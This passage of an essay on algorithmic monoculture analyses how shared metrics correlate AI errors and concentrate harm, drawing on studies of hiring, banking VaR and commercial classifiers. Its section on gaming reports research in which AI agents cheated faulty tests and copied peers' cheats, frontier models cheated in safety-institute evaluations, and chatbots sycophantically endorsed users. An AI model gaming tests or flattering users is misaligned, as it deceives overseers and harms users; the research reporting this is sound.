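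|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, makes a hundred systems worth only about nine independent ones.

A shared metric creates such a correlation directly. Write each system's error as c + u, where c is the error in the metric and u is the system's own error in applying it. If c and all the u's are independent of one another, then

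ρ = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u))

When the metric's error and each system's own error, u, both have variance 1, the correlation ρ between the systems' errors is 0.5, and averaging a hundred systems reduces error variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. If engineers reduce Var(u) to 0.25, each system becomes more accurate, but ρ rises to 0.8 because the metric's error makes up more of the error that remains. The variance of the average falls only from 1.01 to 1.0025, because the improvements don't reduce the metric's error.

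A single shared metric can still be more accurate than several separate ones. If ten separate metrics each have an error variance of σ², and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, their average has an error variance of 0.46σ². A shared metric beats that average if its own error variance is below 0.46σ². This could well happen if researchers pooled the money and data they would otherwise have spread over ten projects. The comparison also favors the separate metrics, because it assumes that somebody averages them.

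### One chance of total failure or many chances of partial failure

Most people will use one AI tutor or one AI financial adviser, rather than averaging the answers of several. Correlated errors don't change how likely each person's system is to be wrong, but they do mean that when it is wrong, more of other people's systems are wrong at the same time.

Suppose 100 systems each serve 1% of a population. Each system's metric has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, perhaps because it omits something that has started to matter. The expected number of failures per year is 100 × 0.01 = 1, regardless of how correlated the failures are.

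Suppose each of 100 AI systems has a 1% chance of failing. If they all share one metric and fail together, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all of them do. If each system has its own metric and the failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. But many failures at once are very unlikely. The chance that more than three systems fail is 1.8%, and the chance that ten or more fail is about 1 in 13 million.

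Which arrangement is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures.

| How failures cause harm | One shared metric | 100 independent metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure does one unit of harm | 1 unit expected | 1 unit expected |
| Disaster strikes if ten or more systems fail | 1% chance of disaster | About 1 in 13 million |
| Disaster strikes if any system fails | 1% chance of disaster | 63% chance of disaster |

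The clearest reason to fear a shared metric is that shared errors can push harm past a threshold, such as the number of patients local clinics can treat. The clinics can handle the people who follow harmful advice from one diet app. But if a hundred apps optimize the same metric and all give that advice, the clinics may run out of beds, and people with unrelated illnesses will suffer too.

A lack of alternatives has a similar effect. When all 100 apps have the same fault, users have no safe app to switch to or compare theirs with. If only one app were faulty, its users could switch to any of the other 99, and they might notice the fault because their friends' apps recommend something else.

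Whether people can undo the harm also matters. If they can, a shared metric has an advantage, because one correction repairs all 100 systems, whereas separate metrics may each need their own. But if a faulty metric leads a whole generation of children to grow up with few friends, fixing the metric will not give them those years back. With independent metrics, a fault in one would probably have affected about 1% of the children, and everyone else could have learned from what happened to them.

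Sharing one metric is much safer than using many when a single failure is enough for disaster. If each of 100 systems controls one section of a flood barrier, a breach in any section floods the city, and further breaches make little difference. Using 100 different metrics creates 100 chances for a bad metric to cause that first breach. The argument that variety is safer is therefore weaker if one sufficiently powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself.

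The example assumes that the shared metric is as likely to fail as each separate one. More people would check a shared metric, which should lower the risk of failure, but more people would also try to game it, which should raise that risk. Even a small annual risk adds up over time. If there is an independent 1% chance of total failure each year, the chance of at least one within 50 years is about 40%.

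Real systems will fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence, and their pairwise correlation is not enough to determine exactly where. For example, 100 systems might each have a 1% failure rate, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two. The chance that all 100 fail together is 1 in 1,000 if a tenth of the risk comes from one cause that hits every system and the rest is independent, but practically zero if the common causes only make failures somewhat more likely. A measured correlation is therefore useful for predicting the accuracy of an average but less useful for predicting a catastrophe.

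### How similar AI systems' errors are now

No universal welfare metric exists, so nobody can measure ρ for one. But researchers have found that language models quite often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. These are rates of agreement, so they cannot replace ρ in the formula, but they are well above what independent errors would produce.

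Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. This may be because improvement removes the errors peculiar to each system and leaves the shared ones, as in the c + u model above. If so, waiting for better models will not restore the lost variety.

AI systems that make similar errors are also worse at auditing one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

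Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.77, ranging from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Some outcomes had probably appeared in some of the models' training data, but the mean correlation was still 0.78 after removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

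Spiro also tested whether these errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward the truth, and after controlling for that, Spiro found no statistically detectable influence from the models. This is weak evidence either way, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than these models, so they have less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot.

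Another of Spiro's results suggests that influence may have run from people to models. Before ChatGPT, the community's errors across five topics already resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro takes this to mean that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Five topics are too few to establish this, but human bias is a plausible source of shared error, and it would also affect a welfare metric built from human judgments.

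In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated betting markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy working alone (70.2%). Markets with 40 copies did no better than markets with five. Models from four different families had an average error correlation of 0.40. At that correlation, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

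Begin and colleagues also compared versions of the same model before and after preference training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. This is fairly direct evidence that a training signal can make errors more alike. But the comparison was between copies of the same model, whose answers may just have become less varied, so it does not establish that preference training makes different companies' models converge. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so its copies became more alike partly because they became more accurate. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have inflated all of these correlations.

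### Similar compared with what?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a serious objection to research of this kind. To say that models agree too much, a researcher must first decide how much independent models would agree, and the answer can change with that decision. (Nikhil Garg is an author of this paper and of the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own work.)

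The main complication is that questions vary in difficulty. Suppose two students who never communicate are each right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If the test has equal numbers of both, each student is right 70% of the time overall. A researcher who knew only that figure would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. This actually happens on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, which averages 66%. The extra eight points come entirely from the difference in difficulty, though they look like evidence of copying.

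The excess agreement shrank greatly when Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for the smaller leaderboard that Kim and colleagues had used. For some pairs of models, it became slightly negative. On the larger leaderboard, some structure remained, and models tended to cluster by developer.

Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real dependence between models. Researchers usually infer that a question is hard when many models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the adjustment will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenAI's models, which show little excess agreement when analyzed alone and more when analyzed alongside models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement while treating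 the models' errors as independent.

Spiro's correlations have a related problem. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors even though neither has influenced the other, because on each question both miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from surprising outcomes that any forecaster would have missed.

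How much this objection matters depends on what the measurement is for. If 100 systems fail together because the cases are hard, the clinics are just as full as if the systems had copied one another. The baseline matters for choosing a remedy, because replacing some of the systems with different ones helps if the cause is a common design but does little if the cases are hard for every system. With a shared welfare metric, we would know the cause of at least some of the correlation, because the designers would have put the same c into every system.

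### Human approval and value-at-risk

Researchers have studied two real cases in which many organizations adopted a similar target or measure, and the results point in different directions.

The first is human approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 chatbots from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On average, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the chatbots sided with the poster 51% of the time.

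In an experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so companies that train their chatbots on user approval would all reward sycophancy.

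For someone who wants a second opinion, the correlation between chatbots matters as much as the 51%. Suppose a person is in the wrong, and each of three chatbots has a 51% chance of siding with them. If the chatbots err independently, all three will side with the person in only 13% of cases. If they always err in the same cases, the figure is 51%. Cheng and colleagues report average rates, so we cannot tell where the actual figure falls between 13% and 51%. Their study also does not establish that approval caused the sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues' checkpoint tests found that most of it was present before preference training began.

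The second case comes from banking. A bank's value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss it expects to exceed only rarely. For example, a ten-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million in one ten-day period out of 100. From January 1998, international rules let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses, provided the models used a ten-day horizon, 99% confidence and at least a year of past data.

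Every bank that uses value at risk (VaR) misses the same danger, because VaR does not measure how bad the rare losses are. A trade that usually makes $1 million but has a 0.5% chance of losing $500 million can leave a 99% VaR unchanged, since the chance of the loss is below the 1% cutoff.

Persaud (2002), in *The folly of Value-at-Risk*, argued that common risk methods make markets less stable. Investors with the same data and similar risk limits look for assets that have had high returns, low volatility and low correlation with each other. They find the same ones, and their buying pushes up the price. When one of these assets falls sharply, many investors exceed their risk limits at once and sell it along with others they hold. Assets that used to move separately now fall together, which raises measured risk further and forces more sales. Persaud's main example was Asian currencies, which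 looked like an excellent way to diversify in 1995 but had terrible, highly correlated returns by the first half of 1998.

A welfare metric could be accurate until every system acts on it, which would make the failure worse than an ordinary shared error. For example, if every career adviser recommended nursing because nurses reported high satisfaction, the extra applicants could make nursing jobs harder to get and less satisfying.

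*Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) tested the argument about banks and found little support for it. The selling spiral requires banks to hold similar positions, so their trading revenues should rise and fall together. Among 11 large American banks between 1995 and 2003, the average correlation of trading revenues was only 0.16. Their VaR-based capital charges did not move together either, with an average correlation of −0.03. The two largest trading operations, JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America, were an exception. Their revenues had a correlation of 0.71, and together they held 69% of the sample's trading assets.

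Jorion's figures are quarterly, so they could miss a few days of panic selling, and they end well before the 2008 financial crisis. They also cover only banks, while Persaud was talking about investors in general. Still, they are good evidence that organizations can share a measure for years without behaving alike. One likely reason is that VaR was a limit, not a goal. Each bank was trying to make money in its own way, and many had capital to spare, so the limit rarely constrained them. If every AI system maximized the same welfare metric, the systems would have much less room to behave differently.

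### When everyone games the same target

Gaming a metric often takes work, and a shared metric makes that work more profitable. If a trick costs £1 million to discover and earns £50,000 from each system it fools, it is profitable only if it fools more than 20 systems. When 100 systems use the same metric, the trick earns £5 million. A shared metric also helps defenders, because one repair protects all 100 systems, but they have to know about the trick first.

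*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models when people will game an evaluation. In its example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour spent preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework only. If only the test counts, an hour of preparing to cheat earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2. If the two scores are added with equal weight, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating earns 3.

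Whether a grading scheme can make students study depends on how much cheating it takes to replace an hour of studying. An hour of studying earns 2 points on each measure. Earning the same points without studying takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating on the test and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 1⅓ hours in total. Studying takes less time, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof shows that some weighting of the two measures will make students study. If each kind of cheating earned 5 points an hour, the replacement would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could make students spend all their time studying.

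If a welfare metric relies on a single survey question, the easiest way to raise the score may be to influence how people answer. A metric that combined satisfaction, health records and friends' reports would be harder to game, because a real improvement in someone's life tends to raise all three, while a trick usually raises only one. The danger therefore comes more from relying on one measurement than from reporting one final number.

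Hedden and Raghavan use this model to answer the worry that monoculture encourages gaming, pointing out that variety can encourage it too. If every employer uses a different hiring algorithm, an applicant may do best to game one employer's algorithm, which could greatly improve the chance of a job there. Becoming a better worker would improve the chances everywhere, but only slightly. Averaging all the algorithms into one score that every employer uses would make gaming any one of them less valuable, so a well-designed monoculture could discourage gaming.

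Their reply works for job applicants because an applicant needs only one job. It works less well for AI developers who want high scores from every regulator and customer. Fooling one metric out of ten would gain these developers little, so separate metrics do make gaming less rewarding for them, though an average of the same ten metrics could have much the same effect.

Tricks for cheating tests can also spread from one AI system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write code for a problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code that cheated the test.

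Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Of those who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 34% of the agents who saw them in the record cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

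A copied cheat is useful only to an agent that faces the same flaw. Every agent would face it under a shared metric, but many cheats would fail when copied between agents with separate metrics. This is an inference, since Vaid did not compare agents working toward different metrics. The spread of cheating in the networks also had limits. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rules. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had passed.

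Systems with the same incentive to cheat can do so at very different rates, which limits how correlated their cheating can be. Suppose one system cheats in 1% of cases and another in 60%. Even if the second cheats in every case where the first does, the correlation between them cannot exceed about 0.08, because the first does not cheat in most of the cases where the second does.

The limit on correlation is much higher for systems with similar error rates. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, so the correlation between their cheating could be as high as 0.78. Finding the actual correlation would require knowing whether the two models cheated on the same tasks.

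The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models, including alignment training. This is encouraging because it means a shared target does not force every system to game it. But a system that never cheats can still do harm if the metric omits something people value, and every other honest system optimizing the same metric will do the same harm.

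## People whom every system misjudges in the same way

A system's average error rate does not show whether it misjudges the same people as other systems do. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If each bank refuses different people, every good borrower can still get a loan from one of the others. If all three refuse the same people, one good borrower in ten cannot get a loan from any of them. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, and so is the average number of refusals per person.

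### Measuring outcome homogenization

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every system. They measure it with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems, so the denominator is the share of people every system would fail if the failures were independent. H is 1 when the observed share equals this expected share, and higher when failures concentrate on the same people.

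If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, the expected share of people failed by all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 100 people in a city of 100,000.

| People whom all three systems fail | H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 |

The last row is the maximum, because each system fails only 10,000 people in total.

Dividing by the expected share lets researchers compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones, but the resulting ratio, H, doesn't show how many people are affected. H is 10,000 if three systems each fail the same 1% of people. If the three systems instead each fail half of all people independently, H is only 1, even though 12.5% of people are failed by all three. Anyone judging a shared welfare metric would need to know both H and the number of people every system fails.

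### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues expected H to rise when systems share components, and first tested this with training data. They trained three models on American census records to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty threshold, and whether they had health insurance. In one condition, all three models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from the records of different people, drawn at random from the same source.

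Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing records generally raised H, though some comparisons showed no difference or the reverse. The error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so checking only accuracy would have missed the effect. H was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only groups can therefore overlook people whom every system fails.

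The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In one experiment, models had to tell from photographs whether celebrities were wearing earrings or a necklace. The models trained from scratch had the highest H, although the researchers had expected models built on the same foundation model, CLIP, to fail on the same people more often. With text, H was highest, as expected, when developers left the shared foundation model unchanged and added only a simple classifier. But a method that altered less than 0.1% of the foundation model's parameters gave about the same H as one that altered all of them.

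The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. If they are right, the number of components that systems share matters less than how narrow those components are. A welfare metric could be very narrow, perhaps a single survey question.

### Commercial systems and job applicants

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same pattern in products that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already selling. It compared three commercial systems on each of 11 datasets. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The ratios below are calculated from the error rates the paper reports for four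 of the datasets.

| Dataset and task | Expected share of cases that all three fail | Observed share | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, judging whether a text is positive or negative | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| DIGIT, recognizing spoken commands | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI, judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT, recognizing spoken commands | 0.004% | 1.0% | About 260 |

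Often, all three systems failed on about half of the cases that the most accurate one got wrong. A person failed by the best product would then have only about an even chance of finding another that worked.

Improvements to the systems did not help these people much. When one of the three systems improved from one year to the next, cases that both of the others got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes it could have fixed, but only about 10% of the mistakes it did fix. In one update, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases that the other two had failed, but started failing 78 others that they also failed.

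Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions and found that the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous. But the models' shared failures depended on skin color. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their failures were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin color.

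Some of the overlap in these results comes from cases that are simply hard, and Jo and colleagues raise the same objection to measures of model similarity. Toups and colleagues calculate that difficulty alone could explain their commercial results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. All three emotion-recognition systems misclassified some photographs that human annotators agreed about.

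*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real decisions, uses records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs through pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Pymetrics trained its models on the game results of each client's own employees, but applicants to different employers played mostly the same games, and the company reused their results for 330 days. The models recommended against 41.8% of applicants for the average position.

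Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, with each applicant facing the average rate of negative recommendations, the figure would have been about 0.02%, though people who apply for ten jobs may not be average applicants. By contrast, in an earlier experiment where researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

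When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, however, each applicant received a recommendation from at least one. Applicants would still have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

### Why rejection by everyone is worse

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an employer who arbitrarily interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces does not wrong the applicants it turns away. The applicants could complain only that the employer was pursuing its own interests badly, and employers do not owe applicants efficiency. Exceptions include cases where the employer has promised to use other criteria or uses the rule to discriminate by race.

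If every employer adopts the shoelace rule and rejects people with brown laces, those people cannot find work at all. Creel and Hellman think that a harm this large needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. A sensible rule is justified by helping employers find good workers, but they doubt that even this is always enough. The exclusion is more serious when more decision-makers use the rule and when they control something more important. Being unable to get any job is much worse than being unable to get one particular job.

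*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity, and it is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. The standard example is a society in which only warriors live well and a single test at age 16 selects them. Even a legitimate test, one that picks the best warriors from children who all had the same training, can be too severe a bottleneck because it leaves someone with a gift for music no way to succeed.

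Jain and colleagues imagine a single algorithm that gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. They accept that this society offers the variety of opportunity that matters, so they do not object to a single algorithm as such. Different models and decision-makers are valuable only if they lead to different outcomes. By this standard, a shared welfare metric could be acceptable if it excluded nobody for long.

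But Fishkin also wants a society to have many different values and goals. Jain and colleagues set this principle aside for algorithms, reasoning that algorithms rarely determine what a society rewards. A welfare metric built into every AI system would be an exception, because its weights would determine which kinds of life those systems supported.

### The fixed-places reply

Hedden and Raghavan deny that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If two employers rank applicants identically, one hires the top applicant and the other hires the runner-up. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Using different algorithms would help more people find work if employers hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but that would require more jobs.

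Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking is equally likely.

If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C comes last in two of them, so C's chance of having no job is one third.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C goes without a job if Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Firm 1 ranks A first in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 ranks B above C in three of its six, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. C also goes without a job in the six pairs where Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. C's chance of having no job is therefore 12/36, again one third.

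The argument also applies to groups. Polyculture can exclude a whole group even though 90 algorithms are less likely than one to be biased against it, because people can miss out without being ranked last. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second gets no job if each firm hires a different first choice. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a whole group is excluded, while using many might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one will never exclude a whole group, but using many could still do so by accident.

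Critics might answer that a shared algorithm excludes the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can do this too. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C, which leaves B out of work. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again. If the firms shared a ranking, the person out of work would change whenever someone new ranked last.

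They also reject the idea that polyculture must be fairer because it gives more people some chance. If two candidates merit 90% and 10% chances of getting a job, guaranteeing the job to the first is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

The reply is convincing about the number of people without jobs. The pymetrics data does not contradict it, because the data shows whom the models recommended, not who ended up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan think passing a screening stage is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

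In the three-candidate example, suppose Firm 1 ranks A first, B second and C third. If Firm 2 uses the same ranking, B is certain to get a job and C is certain not to. If Firm 2 has its own ranking, B and C each have a 50% chance. Sharing a ranking helps B as much as it hurts C, so it does no harm on average. But if Firm 1 wrongly ranked C last, sharing also removes the chance that Firm 2 will correct the mistake.

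### A market that pushes back

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that firms with the same ranking may pursue the same candidates and fail to fill their jobs. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) start from the simplest case, in which every firm interviews the top scorers and each applicant gets the same interview decision from all of them. They then study whether firms that anticipate one another's choices would spread their interviews more widely.

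In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated this sort of crowding in a freight market. Each day for 30 days, 50 AI agents each had to book one truckload with one of 20 carriers. Each agent named three carriers in order of preference, and the load went to the first one with room. Carriers raised their prices when they had to turn work away. For example, a carrier with requests for three times its capacity charged 20% more the next day.

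On the first day, the favorite carrier got 14 to 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favorite when they faced the same carriers. But the favorite soon filled up and became expensive, so the agents' loads went elsewhere. The top three carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to about 42%. If the agents had chosen at random, it would have been 18%.

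Some carriers that the ratings had misjudged also recovered. One had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favorite still lost its lead, but it took longer. This suggests that limited capacity was the main reason for the decline.

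This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' net benefit. Using models from all three companies had no clear effect, but showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the net benefit.

In this simplified simulation, all agents had nearly the same instructions and a carrier's reliability had no effect on its deliveries. The results still support Hedden and Raghavan's point that a shared ranking does less damage when the top choice can run out. Even so, in some runs a few carriers were never chosen first in the final week.

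### When help can't run out

Hedden and Raghavan say their defense relies on a fixed number of places and on nobody holding two at once. They contrast this with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that shared a ranking would leave more actors without an award. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

Some of what a welfare metric would allocate is limited in number, as jobs are. A care home with 40 beds takes 40 residents whichever metric it uses. But a system that gives advice can usually advise one more person without turning someone else away.

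Suppose three AI systems look for signs of depression: a doctor's assistant, a workplace assistant and a phone app. Each offers help to anyone whose welfare score falls below a threshold, and each misses 10% of the people who need it. Assume that all three miss the same people if they share a metric, and that their errors are independent if they use separate ones.

| Offers of help | People in need, shared metric | People in need, separate metrics |
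|---|---|---|
| Three | 90% | 72.9% |
| Two | 0% | 24.3% |
| One | 0% | 2.7% |
| None | 10% | 0.1% |

The systems make an average of 2.7 offers per person in both cases. But if one offer is enough, the shared metric leaves a hundred times as many people without help. The fixed-places reply does not apply, because the help these people miss does not go to a runner-up.

Separate metrics can lead to more unnecessary help. If each system also offers help to 10% of people who are well, 10% of them receive it under a shared metric, while 27.1% receive it at least once under separate metrics. Separate metrics could therefore be worse when unnecessary treatment is dangerous. They are most valuable when missing someone who needs help does much more harm than offering it to someone who doesn't.

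Jain and colleagues describe an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' past medical costs to estimate their future needs and select people for extra care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. If every hospital and insurer estimated need this way, a patient could not escape the error by switching to another.

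### A person whose answers barely move

Ines, a hypothetical retired nurse, habitually answers 5 when surveys ask how satisfied she is with her life. An improvement that would raise most people's answers by a full point raises hers by only 0.2, so a metric that counts WELLBYs would undercount her gains. If her answers were merely two points too low but rose as much as other people's, that metric would not disadvantage her, because a one-point rise counts the same anywhere on the scale. A metric that gave priority to the least satisfied would even favor her.

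Suppose each session with an AI system costs money, so every system offers another weekly session only if it predicts that the person's answer will rise by at least 0.08 points. Ines benefits from the sessions as much as anyone else.

| Weekly session | Rise in most people's answers | Rise in Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.02 |

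Most people get four sessions a week from each of the four systems, but Ines gets one from each, so she gets four in total while they get 16. Her health assistant teaches her some exercises after a hip operation but doesn't check whether she is doing them correctly. Her benefits adviser files a claim but doesn't pursue the appeal. Her social planner arranges one lunch a week, and her language tutor gives her one lesson.

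If human staff ran a fixed number of sessions, other people would get the 12 that Ines misses, just as a job that one person doesn't get goes to someone else. When AI systems run the sessions, nobody gets the ones she misses, so total welfare falls. Ines could get more help by exaggerating her answers, but only if she knew how the systems worked.

Suppose that only the tutor relies on survey answers. The health assistant measures how far people can walk, the benefits adviser counts the money it recovers, and the social planner counts the friends people see. If these measures register Ines's progress normally, she gets 13 sessions a week. The measures will misjudge other people, such as a man whose exercises relieve his pain without helping him walk farther. But he loses help from only one system, whereas Ines loses it from all four under the shared metric.

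A utilitarian could still prefer the shared metric if the gains from its accuracy for everyone else outweighed the losses to people like Ines. On Creel and Hellman's argument, her exclusion itself needs a justification, which is harder to give here than in hiring. An employer who rejects a good applicant can say that the algorithm serves the employer's purposes. But these systems are meant to improve their users' lives, and they are failing to do that for Ines.

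Creel and Hellman propose keeping several models that perform about equally well and choosing one at random for each decision, so that a person isn't subject to the same model's mistakes every time. This would not help Ines if all the models were trained on the same survey answers, because they would all misjudge her. To help her, the random choice would have to be among different metrics.

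## What is lost when systems stop judging independently

Hedden and Raghavan's fixed-places reply concerns how many people get jobs, but employers also care about who gets them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can hire worse people with a shared ranking than with two less accurate private rankings. This can happen even when each firm gains by adopting the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does.

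### Two firms and three candidates

In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor, who sells the same one to everybody. Each firm hires the highest person on its list still available.

Suppose three candidates, Ada, Ben and Cal, are worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. The correct order is the most likely, and each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a number φ, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking. Let φ be 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one.

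| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, private | Probability, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Cal | 0 | 38.10% | 41.39% |
| Ada, Cal, Ben | 1 | 19.05% | 18.81% |
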